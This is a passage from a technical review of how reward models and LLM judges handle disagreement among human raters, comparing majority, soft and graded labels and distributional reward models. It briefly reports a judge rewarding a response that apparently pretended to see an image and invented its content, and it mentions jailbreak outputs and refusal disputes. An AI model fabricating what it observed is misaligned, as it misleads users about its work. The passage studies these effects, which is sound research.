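The judge can also state its confidence in words or numbers. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge and human annotators decided which of two stories was more similar to a reference story and rated their confidence up to 5. The judge gave 5 on most samples. On those samples, it matched the human choice 97.0% of the time when the annotator's confidence was also 5, but only 66.7% when the annotator's confidence was lowest. The judge therefore gave 5 both to easy cases and to cases that people found hard. When it gave 2 or 3, its agreement with people was close to chance, but these scores were too rare to identify most difficult cases. The human scores measure each annotator's doubt, not disagreement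 between annotators.

### Models that hesitate where people disagree

Newer models' answers vary with human disagreement on at least one task. In the court-opinion study by Zheng and colleagues, each question had two opposing answers and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". The study tested ten models released in 2026. All ten chose the third option more often when the three annotators split 2–1 than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers.

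This result is compatible with judges' failure to call ties on split pairs, because the tasks differ. The third option in the legal task lets a model express doubt, whereas "tie" means that the responses are equally good. A judge that found the responses very different but expected people to disagree would have no suitable answer. An easy experiment would be to offer judges an option such as "people would disagree about this".

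Second, the annotators could also choose "hard to say". If all three gave different answers, one must have chosen it, and a 2–1 split might be two annotators who picked a side and one who was unsure. The models' scores may therefore reflect human uncertainty more than human opposition. A tester could check this by looking only at questions where annotators picked opposite sides and none chose "hard to say".

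Zheng and colleagues also found that seven of the ten models most often differed from an annotator by choosing "hard to say" when the annotator had picked a side. The other three, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, most often differed by picking the opposite side. Hesitation may therefore be a weaker sign of a split pair in some of the strongest models.

### Disagreement among several models

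A tester can instead ask several models the same question and measure how much their answers differ. Nakamura, Tan and Yean did this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), using texts from 14 political science studies. For each study, 13 models and three human coders classified 100 texts as yes or no, using identical instructions. The paper measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly.

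| Studies | Human coders unanimous | Human coders split |
|---|---|---|
| Higher agreement among coders | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Lower agreement among coders | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed about three times as much on the texts that divided people as on the others. Even on the divisive texts, their average disagreement was a modest 0.25, roughly what two dissenters out of 13 would produce. The true relationship may be stronger than the table suggests, because three coders often agree on a text that would divide a larger group. If 80% of all coders would answer yes, three chosen at random will be unanimous 52% of the time.

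Versions of the signal that take fewer resources may also work. Most of the models changed their answers more often after small prompt changes when a text had divided the coders. Repeated runs of a single model also gave some information, though how much varied by model. Nakamura and colleagues recommend first dropping models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another, because their disagreement may reflect poor ability.

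This signal is less certain to transfer to preferences. Some of the coders' disagreement came from unclear instructions. When the team rewrote one study's instructions, agreement among the human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. An underspecified prompt may divide models in the same way it divides people, but a difference in taste may not. If every judge in a panel prefers longer answers, the panel will be unanimous on a pair that splits human raters by length. In the Arena analysis described earlier, users agreed with a unanimous panel of twelve judges only 60.6% of the time.

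Few of these signals have been tested on predicting rater disagreement over comparison pairs, which is what a developer needs them to do. The table shows what each study used.

| Signal | Items | Human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | Comparison pairs | Votes from three to five raters | No better than guessing |
| Judge's tie verdict | Comparison pairs | Votes from three to five raters | No more ties on MultiPref splits than on agreed preferences |
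| Gap between a judge's scores | Pairs of figures | Mostly one person's choice | Predicts a match with that person |
| Token-level confidence | Pairs of search passages | Relevance grades | High even when verdicts contradict each other |
| Stated confidence | Pairs of stories | One person's choice and confidence | Top score on most samples |
| "Hard to say" answers | Court opinions | Labels from three annotators | More frequent where annotators differ |
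| Disagreement among models | Political texts | Labels from three coders | About three times higher where coders differ |

Disagreement among models is the strongest candidate not yet tested on comparison pairs. Cao and colleagues have enough judge verdicts for such a test, but their human study covers only 23 cases. Besides the 21 described earlier, it has two on which the raters always agreed about the winner, too few to give a detection rate.

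The 500 Infinity-Chat pairs would allow a proper test because each has 25 human votes. Ten judges that see every pair in both orders would produce 10,000 verdicts. The tester could rank the pairs by how much the judges disagree and calculate the AUROC separately for pairs that raters called ties and pairs on which they took opposite sides. Running the reward margin on the same pairs would show whether the judges' verdicts improve the results enough to justify the extra computation. The votes could also be used to test reward models that learn the spread of raters' opinions directly.

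## Choosing the training label for a split pair

Developers cannot tell from small margins which pairs divide raters, so they have to work from the votes. There are five common ways to turn the votes on a pair into a training label. Suppose four raters compare responses A and B. One finds A clearly better, two find A slightly better, and one finds B slightly better.

| Option | What the reward model trains on | Margin that fits the label |
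|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A wins | No finite margin is large enough |
| One example per rater | A wins three times, B wins once | 1.10 |
| Soft label | 75% for A | 1.10 |
| Graded label | 69% for A | 0.79 |
| Drop the pair | Nothing | Depends on other pairs |

The graded label is the average of the four scores, where a clear preference for A is 1, a slight preference for A is 0.75 and a slight preference for B is 0.25.

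### The gradient for each label

For a soft label q, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss L at a margin z is σ(z) − q, as the discussion of votes and margins explained. It follows from two derivatives, 1 − σ(z) for ln σ(z) and −σ(z) for ln(1 − σ(z)):

dL/dz = −q(1 − σ(z)) + (1 − q)σ(z) = σ(z) − q

For a 3–1 vote and a reward margin of 1.10, the slope of the loss is 0 with the soft label but −0.25 with the majority label, so training on the majority label keeps pushing the two rewards apart.

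When a pair's votes split three to one, training on each vote separately produces three slopes of σ(z) − 1 and one of σ(z), where z is the margin between the two responses' scores. These add up to 4(σ(z) − 0.75), which is four times the slope for the soft label. For n raters the factor is n. The best margin for the pair is the same, but pairs with more votes get more weight in training. In HelpSteer2, the most contested pairs have up to five votes, so they would get up to five thirds the weight of a pair with three. Dividing each example's loss by the number of votes on its pair removes the difference.

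A developer can also pick one of the recorded votes at random each time the pair comes up. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this gives the same expected loss and gradient as the soft label, with extra noise. The variance of the loss's slope is q(1 − q), where q is the share of votes for one response. That is 0.25 for a 2–2 vote, 0.19 for a 3–1 vote and 0 for a unanimous one, so the extra noise comes only from pairs on which raters disagree.

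A test of this idea used photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories, and scored each classifier by its average loss against the full set of human labels. With all the votes, training on majority labels gave a loss of 0.728, compared with 0.510 for soft labels and 0.505 for randomly drawn votes. With only five votes per image, cycling through the individual votes did better than soft labels, at 0.565 against 0.586, but the gap is small and each of these results comes from five training runs.

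The classifiers were trained on each image 200 times, whereas developers often train reward models for only one or two passes over the data. If each pass used only one vote per pair, the reward model would not be trained on most of the votes, so each pass should include all of them, either as separate examples or as a soft label.

### When the label changes the ranking

On a single pair, a majority label and a soft label favour the same response and differ only in how strongly. With three or more responses, they can put different responses first. Consider a vague request with three possible answers:

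- A asks the user to clarify.
- B covers several readings of the request.
- C guesses one reading.

Suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40%, who dislike being asked questions, rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Majority label | Bradley–Terry prediction after training on all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | A wins | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | A wins | 78% |
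| B against C | 100% | B wins | 82% |

Suppose raters compare three responses, A, B and C. A wins 60% of the votes against both B and C, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C averages 20%. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all the votes, with each pair equally common, gives B a reward of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. It ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. Majority labels rank A first, because A wins both of its comparisons.

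The pooled votes produce this result because a single reward per response can't fit all three vote shares. A 60/40 vote corresponds to a reward margin of 0.41, so A would have to be 0.41 above both B and C. B and C would then have equal rewards, which predicts a 50/50 split, but every rater prefers B to C. The best compromise misses each share by about 18 percentage points.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people's preferences depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who is voting, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against the alternatives. This ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any response any reward, and pairs drawn uniformly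 at random.

Replacing each vote share with 1 or 0 extends the same proof to majority labels. The average win rate then becomes the fraction of rivals that a response beats by majority vote, so a response that beats every rival (a Condorcet winner) always comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the lack of this guarantee among the weaknesses that Bradley–Terry training inherits from the Borda count.

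Neither ranking is plainly wrong. A is the first choice of 60% of raters and the last choice of the rest, while B is everyone's first or second choice. A developer who wants to avoid responses that many users dislike may prefer B. But the Borda count does not measure how much people dislike a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Mentioning the grant bothers the majority only slightly and helps the minority a great deal, yet it gets a low reward. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, so a soft label would not fix this problem.

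Pooled votes have two further weaknesses that show up in the example:

- **The mix of pairs matters.** If raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C, the pooled votes put A first. Real datasets do not draw responses uniformly, so the order can depend on which models wrote the responses.
- **Raters can gain by misreporting.** If the 60% who favour A claim to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average win rate falls to 0.4 and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive is a known property of the Borda count.

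Most preference datasets have only a few pairs per prompt, so a reward model is rarely trained on a full set of comparisons like this one. It learns from similar responses to different prompts, and the same conflict can arise between types of response.

### Soft and majority labels on four datasets

In 2026, Fang and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. They trained reward models from Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then tested them on RewardBench, which designates a better response in each pair, and PPE-P, which measures how well a model predicts human preferences between chatbot answers.

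They report accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded outcome of 0 or 1. A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

| Model size and training data | RewardBench accuracy, soft | RewardBench accuracy, majority | PPE-P Brier score, soft | PPE-P Brier score, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
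| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| 3B, MultiPref | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.234 | 0.275 |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.276 | 0.291 |
| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.267 | 0.285 |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.262 | 0.310 |

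The 3B model trained on MultiPref shows the trade-off most clearly. Majority labels raised its RewardBench accuracy by about 4 points but worsened its PPE-P Brier score from 0.236 to 0.295, which is worse than predicting 50% every time. But the 8B model trained on MultiPref was more accurate with soft labels. Majority labels gave higher RewardBench accuracy in three of the eight rows and lower accuracy in five.

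The calibration result is more consistent. Majority labels gave a clearly worse PPE-P Brier score in every row except the two for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 may be an exception because its public release leaves out the pairs with the widest disagreement, so the two kinds of label differ less.

Neither benchmark isolates split pairs, so we can't tell from these results whether soft labels help on them. A model can improve its Brier score on PPE-P by shrinking all its margins, which temperature scaling does without new training. A useful control would fit one temperature to the majority-label model on held-out votes and compare it with the soft-label model again. If the gap closed, soft labels would have changed only the scale of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it would close, because training on every rater's label mostly rescaled the margins.

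The preprocessing also limits the comparison. Fang and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each response and discarded pairs whose votes then balanced exactly. Both models therefore trained without the 2–2 pairs, where soft labels should matter most. The "votes" in the PersonalLLM row come from ten reward models, so that row is not evidence about people.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained classifiers to detect sexism in comments written in several Arabic dialects. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones, and the classifiers marked more comments as contested than the annotators did. This fits a general shift towards the middle of the scale. The same shift could happen in a reward model, where it would weaken the preference for a plainly better response.

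### Graded labels

Graded labels also use information that a majority vote discards. For Llama 3, Meta asked raters to grade the strength of their preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". It then merged the top two grades and discarded pairs with the other two.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose keeping all the grades. Their method converts each grade to a number between 0 and 1 and uses it as q in the loss. It assumes that the average grade on a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. Because the loss is linear in q, the grades then give the same expected loss as simple votes of 0 or 1, but with less noise. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, simple votes have a variance of 0.16. If raters can also choose 0.5, and 40% choose 0.5 while 60% choose 1, the average is still 0.8 but the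 variance falls to 0.06.

One test of this used the 27B Skywork reward model as a stand-in for the population. Its predicted preference probabilities were turned into labels with different numbers of levels, and two small models were trained on those labels.

| Label | Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench accuracy | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
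| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Win or lose | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Adding a single middle option produced most of the gain. Accuracy barely changed on held-out pairs from the training dataset. The experiment shows that less noisy labels help, but its labels came from one reward model and were constructed to satisfy the key assumption, so it does not test whether human grades satisfy it.

Human grades may well not match the share of people who prefer a response. A rater who marks A as "slightly better" is usually reporting a mild preference, not estimating that 75% of people would agree. If all four raters call A slightly better, the soft label is 100% for A and the graded label is 75%. The graded label gives a more sensible margin if the developer cares about how much better A is, but it understates the share of raters who prefer A. Liu and colleagues suggest instructing raters that "slightly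 better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Raters would then have to guess other people's opinions instead of stating their own.

A second experiment varied the share of tied pairs while keeping the total number of pairs at 32,768. Replacing a quarter of the untied pairs with ties changed RewardBench accuracy by less than 2 points for both models, but it greatly reduced overconfidence. Loss against the stand-in's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for the Llama model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for the Gemma model. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.69. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell to guessing or below, because the data contained no information about which responses were better. Discarding tied pairs therefore removes a limit on the model's margins. A 2–2 pair with a soft label of 0.5 should also limit them, since its loss is the same as a tie's.

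### Dropping or correcting ambiguous pairs

Researchers have run many experiments on removing ambiguous pairs, but most removed something other than split pairs. In an influential early experiment, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each in a different random order. For each pair, they averaged the ten models' margins in favour of the response the human had chosen. They then sorted the pairs by this average, divided them into tenths, and trained a new model on each tenth alone.

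The two tenths with the lowest averages produced models that did worse than guessing, and the next two produced models that were right about half the time. The model learned something useful from each of the remaining tenths. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths improved accuracy. As a check, GPT-4 labelled a validation set sorted the same way. It agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54% of those near zero and 96% of those with the highest.

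Wang and colleagues call pairs with margins near zero ambiguous. In their example, a user asks for help with a running routine, and one response asks what kind of running the user likes while the other asks what kind of programme they want. Most people would probably find the two equally good. Zhang and colleagues found that small margins do not identify split pairs, so Wang and colleagues' experiment is evidence about near-ties and mislabelled pairs. HH-RLHF records only one choice per pair, so it can't show which pairs would have divided a group of raters.

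Later work has the same limit:

- *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained separate reward models on robust, non-robust and ambiguous HH-RLHF pairs. The robust pairs generalised best.
- *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs whose label a reward model disputed, then trained Llama and Qwen models directly on the remaining comparisons. Results improved on almost all benchmarks. One of the datasets took its labels from GPT-4 scores, so some of the removed pairs were probably errors by a model.
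- *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used simulated data. It replaced the true preference probability on 10% to 80% of pairs with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6, and the learned rewards got worse as the share rose. The replaced values no longer matched the true rewards, so this is closer to adding wrong labels than to adding honest disagreement. The simulation also did not compare keeping the ambiguous pairs with dropping them.

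*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that performance fell sharply on both of its instruction-following benchmarks when it discarded the 90% of pairs with the smallest score differences. This suggests that some hard pairs are useful.

Reversing a label is riskier than dropping the pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared reward models as filters by asking people whether they agreed with the resulting labels. With the older 27B Skywork model as the filter, people agreed with 72% of the labels it kept and 61% of those it reversed. With two stronger models that had to agree with each other, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. A good filter can find real mistakes, but on a question of taste, reversing the label would replace a rater's actual preference with the reward model's.

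Wang and colleagues also tested label smoothing, a milder correction that replaces a label of 1 with the same soft label, 1 − α, for every pair it covers. With α = 0.1, the best margin is ln 9, or 2.20, whether the raters voted 4–0 or 3–1. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates the probability that each pair's label is reversed, using features such as response length. The correction can therefore vary between pairs, but it relies partly on the reward margin and still treats a minority preference as a mistake.

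### Dropping split pairs can make a model more certain

A developer who has several votes per pair can drop the pairs whose votes actually split, but this changes the margin that fits the remaining labels. The table shows what that margin would be for a large group of similar pairs if 75% of all raters preferred the longer response and four raters each chose one response per pair.

| Training data | Pairs kept | Average label for the longer response | Margin |
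|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, all pairs | 100% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Soft labels, 2–2 pairs dropped | 79% | 82% | 1.50 |
| Majority labels, 2–2 pairs dropped | 79% | 94% | 2.68 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 32% | 99% | 4.39 |

Dropping every split pair leaves only the pairs on which all four raters happened to agree, and almost all of those favour the longer response. The reward model then learns that about 99% of people prefer longer responses, so it becomes more certain about the question that divided the raters. Even soft labels are inflated if the developer drops only the 2–2 pairs, as Fang and colleagues did.

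Dropping split pairs can also remove a whole type of response from the data. In the ranking example, a rule that drops pairs with a 60/40 vote or closer would leave only the comparison between B and C. The model would then have no direct evidence on whether to ask for clarification, and the reward it gives for asking would depend on what it learned from other prompts.

Dropping pairs for reasons unrelated to the votes does not have this side effect. Removing every pair with a garbled prompt, for example, does not favour either side.

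### What each label costs and when to use it

Majority labels need at least three votes per pair, and the developer pays for every vote but keeps only the winning label. They suit questions of fact, but on questions of taste they exaggerate how widely the majority's preference is shared.

Soft labels and individual votes suit questions of taste where the developer wants margins to reflect the share of raters on each side. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues more generally that when annotators disagree systematically, their distribution is a better estimate of the right target than any single vote. Training does not require several votes per pair, because one vote on each pair gives the same expected gradient as a soft label. MultiPref's 41,844 votes could therefore have covered 41,844 pairs instead of 10,461, which would have exposed the reward model to more kinds of response.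 The developer would still need a smaller set with many votes per pair for testing, because single votes cannot show which pairs are split.

Adding a grade to a vote takes little extra effort, since the rater has already read both responses. Grades are most useful when the responses are close in quality and raters have clear instructions about what each grade means. They don't help with polarised pairs, because two raters who find A clearly better and two who find B clearly better produce a label of 0.5, the same as four ties.

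Dropping every split pair would discard 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, along with the votes already collected on those pairs. Dropping a pair makes sense when the developer would not want the model to give either response, or when raters misunderstood the task. If the developer has a written policy on the point in dispute, such as when to refuse a request, it can keep the pair and label it according to the policy instead of the votes.

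None of these experiments trained reward models with all five options on the same human votes and then tested them on split pairs. A developer could train the models on MultiPref, which records individual votes and their strength, and test them on Infinity-Chat, which has 25 votes per pair. The comparison should include a majority-label model with a fitted temperature, because otherwise better calibration could come from smaller margins alone.

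## Training reward models that predict how much raters will disagree

The training labels compared so far all produce a reward model that gives each response one number, and developers cannot tell from the gap between two such numbers which pairs divide raters. A distributional reward model predicts the spread of rewards from different raters. It can give a response that some people love and others dislike the same average as one that everyone finds acceptable, but a wider spread. Developers can get a spread from an ensemble of separate reward models or train one model to predict it directly.

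In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training reward models to predict the spread of scores directly. They trained their models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters had been told to pick the more helpful response and others the one that better resisted a harmful request. The models' input did not show which of the two instructions a rater had followed. The predicted spread showed where the two goals conflicted. Penalising a wide spread sharply reduced how often the reward model preferred the output of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to pairs on which several people had voted.

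### From two distributions to five kinds of vote

The mean-and-variance model of Zhang and colleagues reads a prompt and a response and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. These describe a normal distribution of the rewards that different raters would give. Subtracting B's reward from A's gives another normal distribution:

mean = μA − μB

standard deviation = √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

The correlation ρ measures how much raters who like A also tend to like B. If A and B are almost the same text, a rater who dislikes one will dislike the other, so the difference between their scores varies little across raters even when each response divides them. If both responses have a standard deviation of 1.41, the difference has a standard deviation of 2 when ρ = 0 and about 0.5 when ρ = 0.94.

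Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into votes. A rater calls a tie if the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5, slightly prefers A if it is from 0.5 to 1.5, and significantly prefers A if it is 1.5 or more. The same cut-offs with minus signs apply to B. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of raters who cast that vote. The table shows the result for a mean difference of 0.5 in favour of A.

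| Vote | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 31% | 2% |
| A slightly better | 19% | 48% |
| Tie | 19% | 48% |
| B slightly better | 15% | 2% |
| B significantly better | 16% | 0% |

In both columns, half of the raters prefer A. With the wide distribution, 31% prefer B, and with the narrow one 2% do, because nearly everyone else calls a tie. If four raters vote independently, the chance that at least one picks A and at least one picks B is 71% with the wide distribution and 8% with the narrow one, a difference that a single reward margin can't capture.

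The training loss is the KL divergence between the actual votes and the predicted shares, which is the sum over the five labels of the observed share times ln(observed share / predicted share). Before computing it, Zhang and colleagues add 0.05 to every predicted share and rescale, which keeps each share at 4% or more. Suppose two raters find A significantly better, one calls a tie, and one finds B significantly better. After this adjustment, the loss is 0.44 for the wide distribution and 1.40 for the narrow one, so training on this pair widens the predicted spread.

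They set ρ to the fraction of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by η. They tried 0, 0.5 and 1 for η and kept the value that worked best on development data. They also replaced the normal curve's cumulative function with the logistic function, which made training more stable. The logistic function is flatter (at an input of 0.5, it gives 0.62 and the normal gives 0.69), so a σ from the trained model is not exactly a standard deviation.

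### Turning the spread into a warning

To rank pairs by how likely they are to be split, Zhang and colleagues compute

|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

and treat the lowest values as the strongest warnings. They tuned the weight λ on 500 development pairs. With λ = 0.5 and a mean difference of 0.5, two responses with standard deviations of 1.41 score −0.91, and two with standard deviations of 0.35 score 0.15.

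The formula leaves out ρ because ρ comes from the votes that the model is supposed to replace. Two nearly identical answers to a divisive question would both have widely spread scores with similar means, so the formula would flag the pair as divisive, although most raters would call it a tie.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that choices between two responses are not enough to recover ρ, the correlation between normally distributed rewards, but choices of the best of three are. Suppose A and its near copy A′ have the same average reward as a very different response B. Raters then split 50/50 on every pair, whatever the correlation. If they choose the best of all three, about half pick B and a quarter pick each copy, whereas three unrelated responses would get a third each. Tie votes give some of the same information, but a developer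 who needs correlations should collect some three-way choices.

### The five-class model

HelpSteer2's five-point scores allow a simpler design. A five-class model predicts the share of raters who would give each score, and training again minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and actual scores. The response with the higher expected score is treated as preferred. Divisiveness is measured by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s.

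A response scores 0.09 if 30% of raters give it a 1 and another 30% give it a 5. The maximum is 0.25, when raters divide evenly between 1 and 5. A response that everyone rates 3 scores 0. The measure misses milder splits, because a response also scores 0 when half of the raters give it a 2 and the other half give it a 4, even though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere count a two-point gap as a significant preference.

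The five-class model assumes no particular shape for the distribution, so it can give high probability to both ends of the scale, which a normal distribution cannot do. Because it needs a score for each response, Zhang and colleagues trained it only on HelpSteer2.

### How well the models found split pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested these models on the same held-out pairs as their Bradley–Terry models. The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting individual raters' choices, followed by the AUROC for finding split pairs.

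| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every rater's label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, win/lose labels | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, all five labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-class | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

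The third row is the 2023 method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which treats the two rewards as independent, ignores ties and does not distinguish slight from significant preferences. Its accuracy was close to chance. The newer mean-and-variance model changed both the loss and the treatment of correlation. Zhang and colleagues do not report which value of η performed best, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

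Predicting a spread barely reduced accuracy, since the mean-and-variance model with all five labels matched the best Bradley–Terry model on both datasets. Its detection result is solid on MultiPref but weaker on HelpSteer2, where the margin of error is about 0.07, so its score of 0.582 is only just distinguishable from guessing. The five-class model's 0.648 is clearly better than guessing, but its lead over the mean-and-variance model could be due to chance.

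### What an AUROC of 0.65 buys

Suppose the detector's scores are normally distributed among both the split pairs and the rest, with the same variance. An AUROC of 0.65 then means the two averages are only 0.54 standard deviations apart, so the distributions overlap heavily. The next table applies this to 1,000 pairs, of which 150 are split, as in HelpSteer2.

| False alarms accepted | Split pairs found | Other pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs that are split |
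|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 of 150 (23%) | 85 | 29% |
| 29% | 75 of 150 (50%) | 249 | 23% |
| 62% | 120 of 150 (80%) | 524 | 19% |

At the strictest setting, the detector misses 115 of the 150 split pairs. Deleting all 120 flagged pairs from a training set would lower the share of split pairs only from 15% to 13% and throw away 85 pairs on which raters were not significantly opposed.

The detector is more useful for deciding where to collect more votes. Among the flagged pairs, 29% are split, almost twice the rate in a random sample. Collecting 25 votes on each of the 120 flagged pairs would find about 35 splits, compared with 18 for the same number of votes on random pairs. On MultiPref, the AUROC is 0.615 and 11% of pairs are substantial splits. At the same 10% false-alarm rate, the detector would find 19% of those splits, and 19% of the pairs it flagged would be substantial splits.

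Real scores may not follow two normal curves of equal width. If a small group of split pairs has extreme scores, the top of the ranking could contain a much higher share of split pairs than the table suggests. A tester who has the scores should count the split pairs above the chosen cut-off, because the AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including ones nobody would use.

### Searching WildBench for divisive prompts

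Zhang and colleagues used the five-class model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench. For each prompt, they calculated the divisiveness of the responses from the five highest-ranked language models and averaged the five values. They then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, about 5% of the benchmark.

On 21 of the 50 prompts, some models complied and others refused. Another 8 prompts were underspecified. At least 21 fitted neither category. As the section on judges described, WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in every dispute over refusal and mostly marked down requests for clarification.

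The paper also prints the three most divisive prompts, each with the two responses that the judge scored furthest apart out of 10:

- A user asked for details about a person in a linked photo, including hair colour and height. Both responses declined. The one that explained its reasons and suggested alternatives got 7, and a two-sentence refusal got 3.
- A user asked for a "mature" story in which two video-game characters fight. The model that wrote it got 8, and the model that declined and offered a different angle got 4.
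- A user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution by three methods. A response that went ahead as if it had seen the picture got 8, and one that said it could not view images got 3.

On the three least divisive prompts, such as one about walkable cities, the widest gap between two responses was a single point.

The reward model may have picked out prompts on which people would disagree, or prompts on which the five responses differ a lot in kind, with some models answering and others declining. Nobody collected human votes on the WildBench responses, so the experiment can't show which. The third example may not involve a difference in taste. If the model received only the link, it invented the integral, and the judge rewarded an error.

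There was also no comparison group, so refusals might be nearly as common in 50 random prompts, in which case the ranking added little. Mixing random prompts into the set and labelling them all without knowing their scores would settle this. A benchmark designer can still use the ranking to choose which prompts to check by hand, since checking 50 takes an afternoon, but deleting prompts automatically would remove many harmless ones.

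### Why comparisons alone do not fix the spread

If a model trains only on which response won, its means and spreads are partly arbitrary. Under the normal model with independent rewards, the chance that a rater prefers A is

Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative function of the standard normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so every predicted preference stays the same. Fang and colleagues prove this for any positive multiplier. A pair with a mean difference of 0.5 and a combined standard deviation of 2 gives A a 60% chance. So does a pair with a difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, or 0.125 and 0.5.

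Doubling every predicted mean and spread does not hurt a detector, because the ranking of pairs stays the same, as with temperature scaling. The ranking can change if the scale differs between prompts. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the means and spreads for one prompt can double while those for another stay the same, and the model's predictions still fit the votes equally well. In the example with a warning score of −0.91, doubling the numbers for that prompt alone would change the score to −1.82 and move the pair up the list of suspected pairs. A network shares its weights across prompts, which limits this drift but does not rule it out.

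The cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 partly determine the reward scale. Doubling the mean difference from 0.5 to 1 and the standard deviation from 2 to 4 lowers the predicted share of ties from 19% to 10%, so tie votes can be used to tell which scale is right. This works only if "significantly better" means the same reward gap on every prompt.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) looked for evidence on this in HelpSteer3. For pairs with at least three votes, it held out one rater at a time and, when all the others favoured the same response, checked whether the held-out rater did too. The stronger the others' preferences, the more often the held-out rater agreed. The cut-offs assume this pattern, but it would also appear if raters said "significantly better" whenever the gap was large relative to the noise in judging that prompt. The data can't distinguish these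 explanations, since nobody observes the true gap or the true noise. The check also leaves out all cases where the remaining raters split.

Reward models that assign a probability to each score on a fixed list have a similar problem if they train on comparisons. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns probabilities to the scores 1 to 9 and trains on the probability that the chosen response outscores the rejected one. Suppose raters split 50/50 between A and B. The model fits this split perfectly if A always scores 5 and B is equally likely to score 1 or 9. It fits equally well with A and B swapped, so the votes don't determine which response is the divisive one.

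That paper argues that its distributions can capture disagreement among annotators, but its experiments don't test this. They mainly measure accuracy on reward-model benchmarks. The paper's main addition is a coarse label for each response. A "bad" response should score 1 to 3, a "normal" one 4 to 6 and a "good" one 7 to 9. With these labels, the calibration error of its 32-billion-parameter model fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. That error was measured against quality labels that GPT-4o and people had checked, so it shows how well the model is calibrated to correctness, not to how raters were divided.

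### Two quality thresholds per response

Fang and colleagues use similar coarse labels to solve the identification problem. They fix a low threshold τ1 and a high threshold τ2 on the reward scale and ask how often a response clears each one. If q1 and q2 are the chances of clearing them, and z1 and z2 are the points where Φ equals q1 and q2, then

σ = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2)

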